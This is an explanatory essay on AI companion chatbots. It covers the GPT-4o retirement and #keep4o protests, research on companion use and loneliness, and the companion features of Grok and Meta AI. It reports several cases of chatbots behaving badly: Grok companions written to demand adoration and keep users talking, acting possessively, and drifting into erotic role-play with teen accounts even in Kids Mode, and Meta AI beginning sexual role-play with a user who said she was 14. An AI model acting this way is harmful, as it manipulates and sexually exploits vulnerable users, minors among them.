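OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same day. In the launch demonstration, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. According to the release notes quoted in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025), existing GPT-4o conversations would open in GPT-5. OpenAI made the change because ChatGPT's menu of models confused people and many had stayed with the year-old default. GPT-5 would instead choose a suitable model for each request. Developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming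 interface (API), but ordinary users had no transition period.

Days before, OpenAI had written that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. Willison, citing the academic Casey Fiesler, notes that this makes the ethics difficult, because the people most likely to need a more careful model also relied on the old one and could be hurt by losing it without warning.

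Protests began within hours, many under the hashtag #keep4o. One user, who had named their companion Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quoted a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose author credited the model with helping them through anxiety and depression. Others had relied on it for work, including a professional who called GPT-4o a partner in their creative business.

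The day after the launch, Altman announced that GPT-4o would return for subscribers. By August 12 it was back in the menu for all paying users, with a promise of "plenty of notice" before any future removal, whereas Luka had taken weeks to restore the old Replika. Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Brings Back Legacy ChatGPT 4o Model in Response to Outcry* (2025) quotes a post in which Altman said people were more attached to particular models than to earlier technology. He called it a mistake to suddenly remove models that users depended on in their workflows, an apology addressed more to the creative professional than to Rui's companion. According to Fortune, he also told reporters that "way under" 1% of users had unhealthy relationships with ChatGPT. About 700 million people used it each week, so 1% would have been 7 million, and even a small fraction of that would be a lot of people.

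### What the protesters wanted

Two studies examined the #keep4o posts on X. Lai collected 1,482 English-language posts from August 6 to 14, 2025, and two researchers coded each one by hand. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, 13% described dependence on it for work or other tasks, and 6% did both. More than half did not fit any of the study's categories.

Lai also tested whether losing the choice of model turned private grief into a public campaign, using keyword matching to identify posts about lost choice and posts about users' rights. Among posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 27.7% used the language of rights, compared with 14.9% of the rest. The difference came mostly from 31 posts with words such as "forced", about half of which also mentioned rights. Grief was about equally common in posts that mentioned lost choice and posts that didn't. The pattern is suggestive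 and rests on a small number of posts, but it is consistent with people objecting to how OpenAI acted as well as to the loss.

Wu covered a longer period, August 2025 to March 2026, and collected 61,846 original posts in 38 languages. Wu used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to code the posts from written definitions. So far Wu has checked only the coding of users' reasons, comparing it with one human coder's work on 200 posts, and found moderate to good agreement. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship, 31% the model's style and the quality of its replies, and 28% the lack of an equal replacement.

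Users demanded more than the model's return. In 46% of posts containing a demand, they wanted OpenAI to explain its decisions or answer for them, and in 42% they wanted access to GPT-4o. In only 1% did they ask for compensation or a similar remedy. About 2% of all the posts Wu could interpret were mainly about alternatives, such as moving to another product. Lai also found few accounts of users moving, and attributes this to their belief that their companion existed only in GPT-4o. The people Lee and colleagues interviewed evidently did not share this belief, since they had moved their companions from one company's chatbot to another.

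Both studies describe people who chose to protest in public (381 accounts in Lai's and 6,270 in Wu's), so neither can show how the average ChatGPT user felt.

### Retirement in February 2026

When subscribers regained access to GPT-4o, the service was not quite the same. In September 2025 OpenAI's head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had selected. Users who valued GPT-4o for comfort could therefore lose it when they most wanted it.

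On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that retiring it would let the company focus on the models most people use. The percentage makes the group look smaller than it was. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in August 2025, and 0.1% of them would be 700,000 people, though fewer people use ChatGPT on any one day. Free users had also been unable to choose GPT-4o since that August, so its share among users who could choose it was higher than 0.1%.

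OpenAI's retirement notice for GPT-4o cites usage and better replacements, not safety, as the reasons for the decision. OpenAI had raised safety concerns earlier. Besides its admission about delusion and dependency, it had listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. In November 2025, a member of its technical staff wrote on X, "4o is an insufficiently aligned model and I hope it dies soon." By 2026 the company also faced lawsuits over GPT-4o's conversations with users.

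Users argue that GPT-4o's warmth did them good, and many describe relief from loneliness, anxiety or depression. These accounts are evidence of how people felt, but they cannot show whether those people would have done worse with a less flattering model. Users' second argument, that abrupt removal does harm, has better support. It fits what happened at Replika and does not depend on whether the attachment was wise. Even Daring Fireball, which calls GPT-4o's praise "transparently phony" and says its most attached users need help, considers it reasonable for paying customers to expect notice, and in February they received 15 days' notice.

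In its notice, OpenAI answered the first argument by pointing to newer models with settings for warmth and enthusiasm and a choice of tones such as "Friendly". These may satisfy people who mainly missed the style. The experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues gives some reason to check whether a friendlier setting also makes the answers less accurate. For people who had lost a particular companion, these settings could not replace it, and some tried to rebuild it themselves, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported shortly before the retirement in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*. On February 17 OpenAI also withdrew the API version that had followed ChatGPT's updates. The newest fixed version still available to developers dated from November 2024, before the changes of spring 2025.

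## How common companion use is and what it does to users

Published estimates of companion and role-play use range from less than 1% to more than half, mainly because they count different things. OpenAI's figure of 0.1% counted the people who chose GPT-4o on a given day, not the people who used ChatGPT for companionship.

Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) sorts whole conversations with Claude. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) sorts individual messages. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) measures use of OpenRouter, a service that connects developers and users to hundreds of models, by counting tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes. Harvard Business Review ranks uses by how often people describe them in online posts. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI*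 (2026) counts people, using a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults.

| Source | Unit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Conversations with Claude | Companionship and role-play together: under 0.5% |
| Chatterji and colleagues | Messages to ChatGPT | Relationships and personal reflection: 1.9%. Games and role-play: 0.4% |
| Aubakirova and colleagues | Tokens on OpenRouter | Role-play: about 52% of the tokens handled by open-weight models |
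| Harvard Business Review | Online posts | "Therapy & Companionship": the top use in 2025 |
| Pew Research Center | US adults | Companionship: 4%. Emotional support or advice: 10% |

### Why the figures differ

Anthropic started with about 4.5 million conversations, excluded those in which Claude was writing a story or fictional dialogue, and kept role-play only if the user had sent at least four messages. About 2.9% of conversations were "affective", meaning that they were motivated by an emotional or psychological need, and most of these were requests for advice or coaching. Romantic or sexual role-play made up less than 0.1%, which Anthropic attributes to training Claude to discourage it. This figure therefore reflects Claude's behavior as much as what people want from a chatbot. Anthropic also found that long counselling or coaching conversations occasionally turned into companionship,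 similar to the relationships described to Lee and colleagues that began with ordinary help.

The ChatGPT study can miss companion use for a different reason. David Deming, one of its authors, explains in his newsletter forklightning that a model assigned each message to one of 24 topics, with the ten previous messages as context. If a user who calls ChatGPT her husband asks for a dinner recipe, her message therefore counts as cooking. When the researchers sorted messages by the user's intent instead of by topic, 11% counted as "expressing", which, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, usually involves personal reflection, exploration and play. That is nearly six times the share for the topic of relationships and personal reflection, but neither number measures companion use.

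OpenRouter's 52% applies only to open-weight models, which anyone can download and often have looser content filters. These models handled about a third of the service's tokens by late 2025, so role-play with them made up roughly a sixth of all tokens. Nearly 60% of the role-play tokens fell under role-playing games and 15% under adult content, so much of this role-play is probably fiction rather than companionship. OpenRouter's traffic also excludes conversations in the ChatGPT and Claude apps.

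Counting tokens gives extra weight to long conversations, because a model normally processes the whole conversation again before each reply. Suppose every exchange adds 100 tokens. Forty unrelated questions, each in a new chat, use 40 × 100 = 4,000 tokens. A single story of 40 exchanges uses 100 tokens for the first, 200 for the second and so on up to 4,000 for the last. The total is 82,000, about 20 times as many tokens for the same number of user messages.

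Harvard Business Review's ranking, unlike the company logs, probably overstates companion use. Therapy and companionship rose from second place in 2024 to first in 2025, according to IP CloseUp's *Harvard Business Review Research Finds the Top Use of Gen A.I* (2025). Neodata's *How People Are Really Using AI in 2026* (2026) reports that therapy came first again in the 2026 edition, which used nearly 13,000 cases from Reddit, LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube. Deming objects that forum posts are a poor substitute for data on what people type to chatbots. People are more likely to post about falling in love with a chatbot than about using one to tidy up an email.

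Surveys give the best estimates of how many people do this, but the results depend heavily on how the question is worded. Pew's figures of 4% and 10%, published in *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026), come from asking what people "ever" use chatbots for. Among adults under 30, one in five told Pew they got emotional support from a chatbot (*1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026). For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) asked 2,028 British adults a broader question, whether they had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. A third said yes, but only 4% did so daily. Of those who had done it, 68% had used a general-purpose chatbot and 5% a product designed for companionship.

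### From messages to people

A small share of ChatGPT's traffic is still a great many messages. UNU's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* gives both numbers needed for the calculation, the daily total of 2.5 billion and the 0.4% for games and role-play:

$$2{,}500{,}000{,}000 \times 0.004 = 10{,}000{,}000$$

That makes 10 million messages a day. The same sum for relationships and personal reflection, at 1.9%, gives 47.5 million.

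The number of people who send role-play messages to ChatGPT depends on how many each person sends. If each person sends 50 a day, 10 million daily messages come from 200,000 people, or 0.03% of the roughly 700 million weekly users ChatGPT had in August 2025. If each person sends five, they come from 2 million people, or 0.3%. The share of messages could therefore be much larger or smaller than the share of people.

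The evidence suggests that emotional use is concentrated among a few people. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, used automated classifiers to search more than 3 million conversations for cues such as pet names or requests for support, and looked closely at about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode. For most cues, most of these users triggered the classifier in fewer than 1% of their conversations, if at all. The top tenth triggered it regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations. Over time, most users' rates stayed level or fell, while a small group's rose.

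Phang and colleagues found no meaningful difference between users who had filled in ChatGPT's custom instructions and those who had not, although several of Lee and colleagues' interviewees had used custom instructions to create a companion. Most people presumably use that field for other purposes, so checking it would be a poor way for a company to find its companion users.

### Comfort in the short term

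The evidence that companions benefit users comes mainly from experiments lasting a few minutes to a few weeks. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises experiments on loneliness by De Freitas and colleagues, who also studied the Replika update. Talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger, and more than watching YouTube, writing a journal or talking to a task-based AI assistant. The relief was temporary, but it also appeared in a week-long study. Companions seem to have reduced loneliness mainly by making people feel heard.

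Those comparison groups are well chosen. The journaling group rules out the possibility that putting feelings into words is enough by itself, and the comparison with the plain assistant suggests that the companion's manner matters as well as the conversation. The stranger is a fairly weak comparison, since few people would turn to one for regular company. In another experiment in the same review, people who texted a randomly assigned human peer every day became less lonely than people who texted an AI companion. However, the human pairs had met briefly in person first, and it is unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier sessions, so the comparison may have favored the human peers. In a six-week study, college students assigned a wellness-oriented companion had better emotional and general wellbeing than those not assigned one.

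A user can feel better after a conversation with a companion and still become lonelier over a year. The companion might relieve loneliness for an evening but also make it easier not to phone a friend.

### Telling cause from correlation

A single survey can show that companion users are lonelier than other people, but not whether loneliness led them to companions, companions made them lonelier, or both. Following the same people over time helps establish which came first. Even then, an outside event such as a divorce could increase both loneliness and chatbot use.

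Random assignment solves that problem because recently divorced people end up in all the groups in similar numbers. But it only lets researchers measure the effect of what they assigned. If everyone in a trial uses a chatbot and the groups get different versions, the trial can show the effect of the version but not of having a chatbot at all, which would require some participants to go without one. If participants choose how long to chat, any link between time spent chatting and loneliness is still only a correlation, even in a randomised trial.

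### Four weeks with ChatGPT

The last two limits apply to the best-known trial, a joint study by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the full results. The team recruited 2,539 adults and paid $100 to each of the 981 who completed the study. Participants used GPT-4o through ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers assigned each person one of three forms of the chatbot (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice) and one of three tasks. Some received a personal topic each day, such as what they were most grateful for, some received an impersonal one, and the rest chose their own.

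The outcomes were loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and "problematic use", meaning excessive or compulsive use with bad consequences. The table gives the coefficients from the main analysis, which adjusted for participants' starting scores, age, gender and daily use. A positive number means a worse outcome.

| Comparison | Loneliness (scale 1–4) | Emotional dependence (scale 1–5) | Problematic use |
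|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice rather than text | −0.04 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Engaging voice rather than text | −0.03 | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| Personal topics rather than free choice | +0.03 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| More daily use (not randomised) | +0.03 | +0.10 | +0.04 |

The differences between the assigned versions are statistically significant but very small. People using text ended up slightly worse off than people using either voice, which runs against the common assumption that a more humanlike chatbot creates more dependence. One possible reason is that the text conversations were more emotional. About 47% of the text version's messages showed empathy, compared with 43% for the engaging voice and 29% for the neutral one, and people told the text version more about themselves.

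The analysis adjusts for time spent chatting, which averaged about six minutes a day for voice users and a little over four for text users. But voice users chatted longer partly because they were given a voice mode, so comparing people who chat equally long does not quite measure the effect of giving someone that mode. The advantages of voice also shrank or disappeared among the people who used it most.

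Participants' average loneliness fell by 0.02 during the month, and their average time with other people also fell. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues warn that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

The finding that drew most concern, shown in the table's last row, is that people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier at the end, socialised less and depended on it more. When Phang and colleagues divided the same participants into ten groups by total use, the heaviest users showed a significant fall in socialising and rises in dependence and problematic use. The analysis accounts for loneliness at the start, so the result is not just due to lonely people signing up and talking more. Still, someone whose relationship broke down in the second week could have become lonelier and turned to ChatGPT as a result. Participants also spent only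 5.3 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, with a maximum of 28, so the trial provides little evidence about people in long-running relationships with a chatbot, who may spend hours a day on it.

### A measured dose of friendliness

Kirk and colleagues varied something closer to a companion mode. While Llama-3.1-70B was answering, they added or subtracted a *steering vector*, which is a direction in the model's internal activity, like the Assistant Axis. Adding it made the model more "relationship-seeking", so that it joked, claimed feelings and experiences of its own, and showed an interest in the user. Subtracting it made the model cold and formal. An ordinary prompt could have done something similar, but the vector gave finer control over the strength of the effect and was harder for participants to override.

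The 2,028 British adults from the survey each talked to a model set to one of five strengths, from −1 to +1, for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned them to emotional or political topics, and to a model with or without memory of earlier chats. About 89% finished. A second group of 1,506 people had only one conversation and answered questions a month later.

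The next table compares everyone who had a relationship-seeking model with everyone who had a relationship-avoiding one. All results except the last two are on scales of 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (no significant difference) |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
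| Seeing the AI as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 |
| Emotional health | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health, including loneliness | +0.04 standard deviations (no significant difference) |

The friendly models' appeal faded. In the first session people found them 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap was 4 points, partly because users had come to like the cold models more. A company that trains on reactions to single conversations, as OpenAI did before its April 2025 update, will therefore overestimate how much people value friendliness in the long run. Meanwhile, participants grew sadder at parting, especially in the last week, when they were about to lose daily access.

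Kirk and colleagues describe this as a separation of "wanting" from "liking", a pattern known from research on addiction. Over four weeks, about 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. The relationship-seeking models produced one extra person with this pattern for every 23 users, and one for every 11 among those who also had emotional conversations. These are trends in questionnaire answers, not diagnoses. But because participants were randomly assigned, the results are better evidence that a chatbot's manner can cause attachment than anything in the ChatGPT trial.

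The 95% confidence interval for emotional health is narrow, from −0.05 to +0.05 standard deviations, so any average benefit or harm from the friendlier manner over a month was probably tiny. People felt somewhat better straight after talking to the friendly models, but this boost wore off too. Participants assigned to emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with people who had chatted only once, however, the emotional-topics group was no worse off, while the politics group had improved. This comparison with people who chatted once is weaker evidence because the researchers did not randomise who chatted once and who continued. They suggest that emotional conversations took the place of something more useful.

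Engagement and attachment peaked when models were steered toward warmth at a strength of +0.5, and fell at +1, where people seem to have found the model too much. Without steering, the typical model released in 2025 behaved like one at +0.28, and models had been getting friendlier each year. Despite its role in companion products, memory had almost no effect on attachment, perhaps because friendly models felt personal even when they remembered nothing. Four weeks may also be too short to build up a shared past.

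### When reliance becomes overreliance

Sadness at the end of a conversation is not necessarily a sign of a problem. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) define emotional reliance as turning to an AI for emotional support and regulation, and do not consider it a problem in itself. It becomes *overreliance* when it is increasingly intense, compulsive or exclusive, or when it reduces the person's autonomy. A user might be unable to stop, leave important decisions to the chatbot, or put it ahead of other people. A person can behave in these ways without being harmed.

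Nguyen and colleagues looked for signs of overreliance and harm in chats donated by 110 adult users of Replika and Character.AI. Of the 114 transcripts left after they removed those that consisted only of storytelling, 63% contained at least one behaviour linked to overreliance, and 10.5% (12 transcripts) showed visible harm. Fewer than one in ten individual messages contained a behaviour linked to overreliance, but a long transcript has many chances to include one. The sample also leaves out people unwilling to let researchers read their conversations, who could easily be those with the most to hide.

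In *Frictionless Love*, Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked whether a companion's role makes a difference. They extracted 8,207 accounts of interactions with a companion from 248,830 posts in seven Reddit communities and sorted the accounts into ten companion roles, including soulmate, philosopher and coach. They compared the harms people described with six signs of behavioural addiction, such as using the companion to change one's mood, anxiety after quitting and disruption to the rest of life.

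Romantic partners were often associated with changing one's mood (38%) and strong attachment (15%). Disruption to life was more often associated with coaches (25%) and guardians (19%), which is a reason not to judge a companion mode by its sexual content alone. But this result may arise simply because the disruption category includes damage to personal goals, which people who use a coach are likely to write about.

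The posts cannot show that any role causes addiction. The researchers inferred signs of addiction from what people wrote and did not diagnose anyone, and people already in serious difficulty may be more inclined to look for a guardian. About 62% of the posts came from the Replika forum, where some of the distress followed the removal of erotic role-play rather than ordinary use. From the very large Character.AI forum, the researchers kept only posts that other users had scored highly, which probably favours dramatic ones.

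### A year of use, and a break from it

*Living with AI Companions* (late 2026) followed Character.AI users for about a year to examine whether chatbots replace human company. It began with 1,182 people, of whom 439 answered again, including 108 who had stopped using chatbots. Sustained companionship with chatbots predicted less interaction with other people, which in turn predicted lower wellbeing. The result also held among the 331 who were still using chatbots.

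The study covered a year, which is long enough for habits to form, unlike a four-week trial. Its result is consistent with the idea that time with a companion replaces time with people. But two measurements a year apart cannot establish which change came first, and a person could have lost touch with friends and then turned to the app for company. Almost two-thirds of the original participants also did not return. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but any such correction relies on assumptions about why people left.

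The other study, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), compared people who gave up AI assistants with people who kept using them, which the MIT trial could not do. It randomly assigned existing users to stop or continue, balancing the groups by how heavily and how long they had used the assistants. A browser extension blocked 36 addresses of AI services and checked that participants complied. Those who stopped became less lonely and had more social interaction.

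This is the most direct evidence so far that ordinary use of AI assistants can cause loneliness. It may still be consistent with the experiments in which companions relieved loneliness, because the two kinds of study compare different things. De Freitas and colleagues compared a chat with other ways of spending the same short period. The deactivation trial compared continued access with none, so its result also reflects what people do without the chatbot, such as asking a colleague for help. The trial provides little evidence about companionship in particular, because it blocked assistants used for spreadsheets along with those used for comfort.

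The trial may also have missed the users who would find stopping hardest. All 2,895 participants had said they would give up AI for $40 a week, an offer that many people who regard a chatbot as their partner would presumably have refused.

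## Characters as a selling point: Grok and Meta AI, 2023 to 2026

The extra appeal that Kirk and colleagues measured in friendly chatbots is valuable to a company whose assistant trails ChatGPT. People open an assistant when they have a task, and they can take the next task to a rival, but a companion gives them a reason to come back without one. Two large American companies, xAI and Meta, have built on this appeal. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and it became part of SpaceX in February 2026. Meta offers characters inside its social apps.

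### Why add a companion to an assistant

Increasing the time people spend with chatbots is the best documented motive, because some of the evidence comes from inside the companies. *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, cites two people who said Musk repeatedly promoted a new measure in meetings in 2025. The measure, "user active seconds", tracked how long people spent conversing with Grok. XiaoIce's designers had also rewarded long conversations, but they averaged over months so that empty replies would not raise the score. A count of seconds has no such correction unless the company adds one. In July 2025, Business Insider reported on leaked guidelines for contractors training Meta's characters to message users first. A character could follow up within 14 days if the user had sent it at least five messages, and the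 guidelines listed user retention as one of the aims.

The claim that subscriptions were a motive rests more on outsiders' inferences. Sportskeeda's *How to get Grok Companions* reports that xAI put the feature behind its $30 SuperGrok plan at launch, and attributes the paywall to the computing cost of live 3D graphics. In *Grok and @grok on X* (2026), Common Sense Media argues that xAI profits from attachment, since full access to the companions costs money. One reviewer on xAI's App Store page installed Grok only to try its character Ani, then bought a monthly subscription. The review shows that a character can lead someone to subscribe, but not how many people have done so for that reason.

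Companies also want to stand out, and xAI was fairly open about this before it had any animated characters. Its *Consumer FAQs* (2025) invited people to make Grok their "unique and entertaining companion". Grok then ranked dozens of places below ChatGPT among Apple's free apps, which Siddiqui and colleagues describe as a sore spot for Musk. It reached the top ten in January 2026, during an uproar over images in which it had undressed real women and children, so the rise is poor evidence that companions attract users. The App Store reviewer gives a better idea of what an assistant can add to a companion. The reviewer reported that Ani looked things up, played chess by notation and ran a session of Dungeons & Dragons without losing its personality, and thought it far more capable than other AI girlfriend apps.

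Demand for AI companionship already existed. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in April 2025 that the average American has fewer than three friends and wants many more. xAI advertised for an engineer to work on "waifus", a Japanese term for fictional characters whom fans treat as romantic partners. In the survey by Kirk and colleagues, most British adults who had used AI for company or emotional support had used a general-purpose chatbot. This partly supports the companies' statements, and it also means a company can serve much of the demand without building a character.

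### Ani, Rudi and the affection score

xAI launched the companions in July 2025 with two characters, which Desmarais, in *Elon Musk’s Grok releases two new ‘AI companions,’ including an anime girlfriend*, describes. Ani is a blonde anime woman of 22 who strips to underwear on command. Rudi is a red panda, and its alter ego, Bad Rudi, insults the user. Rudi's milder version tells bedtime stories. A male character called Valentine came later. Early accounts of access conflict. Desmarais and Sportskeeda describe a feature for subscribers, while Tom's Guide found it free in the iPhone app. By January 2026 free users had limited access and subscribers had more.

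Siddiqui and colleagues obtained the characters' instructions from the source code of Grok's website. Ani's include "You expect the users UNDIVIDED ADORATION" and call for extreme jealousy, shouted expletives and a readiness for explicit erotica. The Post's reporters conclude that xAI designed Ani to hook people. The instructions for the other companions are stronger evidence of such a design than Ani's, which on their own could just describe a melodramatic character of the kind plenty of adults enjoy in fiction. The other companions' instructions include lines meant to keep the user in the conversation, whoever the character is. One calls for a connection that leaves users "breathless and wanting more right now", and another recommends a fun question or a random story whenever the conversation stalls.

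xAI changed Grok's training as well as its prompt. It had once advised staff on several teams to skip sexual material when reviewing Grok's output, so that the model would not learn from it. According to Siddiqui and colleagues' sources, that practice had changed by the summer of 2025, and one employee's team regularly trained Grok's audio system on sexually explicit conversations. Workers who rated Grok's replies had received a waiver warning of disturbing content. The safety team responsible for preventing major harms had two or three people for most of 2025. Musk and xAI did not respond to the Post's request for comment.

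Ani keeps an affection score. The user's choices in conversation affect whether Ani blushes or sends a heart, and IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's AI company is releasing a new version of its chatbot* reports that repeated interaction unlocks sexual content. Skibidi Times' *Grok AI Companion List*, a much weaker source, says the explicit mode and a revealing outfit unlock at level 5. Grok's own account describes an explicit command and an age check. The two accounts could both be right if a user must also reach that level.

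An affection score is a strange barrier to sexual content because anyone who puts in enough time can pass it, including a 14-year-old whom an age check is supposed to exclude. The barrier was also unreliable. The US National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a campaign group, told Desmarais that an employee, with minimal testing, got Ani to describe itself as a child and to talk about sexual arousal before the explicit mode was on. IBTimes UK relays reports from some users that Ani was still active in the app's kids mode, which filtered Bad Rudi more strictly.

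### What Grok offers in late 2026

xAI expanded the feature over the next year. An app update that xAI had released by September 2025 gave companions their own tab. *Grok Companion Mode 2026 Update*, an anonymous blog post, reports that they reached Android in March 2026 and lists a fifth character, Mika, if Rudi's two versions count separately. AppFollow's *Grok AI*, a copy of the App Store listing for the version of July 24, 2026, still advertises Ani, Rudi and Valentine. The listing describes Ani as a charmer who sends hearts "as your bond grows".

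SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), dated October 27 and in force in December 2026, names SpaceX Super Intelligence as the provider. It sets the minimum age at 13 and requires a parent's permission up to 17. In Australia the company uses age assurance, and people whose age it has not established may be unable to see adult content. Elsewhere it promises safeguards for minors "as required by applicable law", so protection depends on where a teenager lives. An earlier version, xAI's *Terms of Service*, warned that output might not be "appropriate for all ages". The current version warns that users may find output inappropriate "for a particular context", and still mentions sexual situations.

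A clause that matters more to someone attached to Ani lets SpaceXSI change or discontinue all or part of the service for business reasons, or for no reason where the law allows. The company promises notice and refunds if it discontinues the service, but makes no specific promise about individual characters. Replika made a change of this kind in 2023, when it removed erotic role-play and distressed many of its users.

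The app's age rating has risen more than the minimum age has. 9to5Mac noted that Apple rated Grok as suitable from age 12 at launch, although the journalist Casey Newton found that Ani would describe bondage scenes. Apple's rating was 13+ in January 2026, and Protect Young Eyes' *Grok App Review* lists the app as 16+ on Apple's store and "Teen" on Google's. Tech Times UK's *Apple Cracks Down on AI Girlfriends and Boyfriends With Shock 18+ Rule* (2026) reports that Apple will require an 18+ rating by January 12, 2027 for companion services that offer romantic or sexual interaction. If Apple applies this rule to an assistant with a companion tab, Grok will need an 18+ rating or tamer characters.

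Meanwhile, the company has been promoting Grok for work. Hall (2026), in *SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6*, thought in August that the company was repairing Grok's reputation, and pointed to its purchase of the coding tool Cursor and the launch of Grok Bot. SpaceXAI's *Designing Grok Bot for a world of persistent agents* (2026) lists software agents, with names such as Kenny and Jenny, that persist between sessions and start work without a prompt. Ani also has a name, persists between sessions and contacts the user first, but Kenny contacts the user about work, such as a slide deck.

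### Common Sense Media's test

Common Sense Media tested Grok from November 2025 to January 22, 2026, using accounts for ages 13 to 17 in the iPhone app, on the website and on X. Some accounts in the app gave a true age and others a false one. The testers used free and paid plans, with Kids Mode on and off, and tried text, voice, images, video and companions. They avoided tricks that most teenagers would not know.

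A teenager who gave their real age in the app got the default chat, two children's voice modes and one companion, Good Rudi. In long conversations, Good Rudi began answering in the adult companions' voices and took part in erotic role-play, even with Kids Mode on. This looks partly like the persona drift that Lu and colleagues measured, but drift in a model's text would not by itself change its voice, so the app may also have failed to keep its characters separate.

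Other failures concerned the companion's relationship with the user. Companions were possessive, compared themselves with the user's real friends and claimed to think about the user between conversations. When a tester proposed talking all night, the companion agreed at once. When testers expressed worrying feelings, companions offered more companionship instead of suggesting they talk to a parent or counsellor.

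Common Sense Media rated Grok's risk "Unacceptable" overall and on seven of its eight principles, and "High" on the eighth, the use of data. Its report gives examples rather than failure rates, so it cannot show how often an ordinary teenager would have such conversations. Even one such conversation with Good Rudi is a serious failure, though, because the company had chosen that character as the safe one.

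### What "well over half" counted

On June 25, 2026, The Information published what has become the best-known figure about Grok's use. Two recent xAI employees estimated that "well over half" of Grok's overall traffic came from pornographic images and videos, adult role-play chats or other sexual and explicit activity (quoted in Gruber, 2026).

The claim became less precise as it spread. Bell (2026) covered the mixture under a headline about a single feature, *The Most Popular Grok Feature Is, Apparently, Exactly What You Think*. Herald Business called the sources former employees, while the original called them "recent" employees. It also relayed that people used Grok's coding model for sexual imagery because it was cheaper, and that staff had objected to the reliance on adult content.

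The figure does not measure how popular companions are, because it combines sexual images with adult role-play. If Grok handled 100 requests, the explicit share would be 60% whether 50 were for images and 10 for role-play or the reverse. The passage also does not define "traffic", and OpenRouter's token counts showed that the choice of unit can change a share enormously. The Information was writing about Grok's video tools, which SpaceX had promoted before its stock market listing, so images and video may well account for most of the total. The estimate comes from two unnamed people, although as employees they were better placed than outsiders to know.

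Loose content rules seem to have been a large part of what Grok was selling, and customer complaints fit that. For *‘I Want Everything Completely Uncensored’*, Novak (2026) obtained 153 of the 873 complaints mentioning Grok held by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. A subscriber from Minnesota wrote in May 2026 that Grok now blocked video prompts that had worked for weeks, and called it a bait and switch. A user in New Jersey complained that it refused to write a fictional kidnapping and lectured them on morality. Novak could not verify the complaints, but Luka faced the same anger when it removed erotic role-play from Replika. A company that attracts subscribers with permissive rules will lose some of them when it tightens the rules.

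The image and video business has since shrunk. The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team* reports that SpaceX laid off about 60 people, most of the team that had worked on those tools.

### Meta's characters and its leaked rules

Meta opened AI Studio to the American public in July 2024, as it was dropping its celebrity characters. Anyone could create a character by writing its name, personality and instructions, then keep the character private or publish it for others on Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp. Meta gained a large supply of characters without paying celebrities, but it had to moderate what users created.

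In April 2025 Jeff Horwitz of The Wall Street Journal reported on hundreds of test conversations with Meta's assistant, Meta AI, and with user-made characters. Both would engage in sexual role-play, including with accounts registered to minors. In one test the assistant, using the licensed voice of the wrestler John Cena, began a sexual scenario with a user who had identified herself as a 14-year-old girl. Horwitz's sources said that Zuckerberg had pushed for looser limits because he feared missing another trend, as he felt he had with Snapchat and TikTok. Meta denied that he had resisted safeguards.

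Meta said the tests were so manufactured that they were hypothetical, and that sexual content made up 0.02% of the responses its assistant and characters gave to under-18s in a 30-day period. That percentage is hard to interpret without the total number of responses. If the total were 100 million, an invented figure, 0.02% would be 20,000 responses. Meta nevertheless blocked sexual role-play with its main assistant for accounts registered to minors and restricted explicit talk in celebrity voices.

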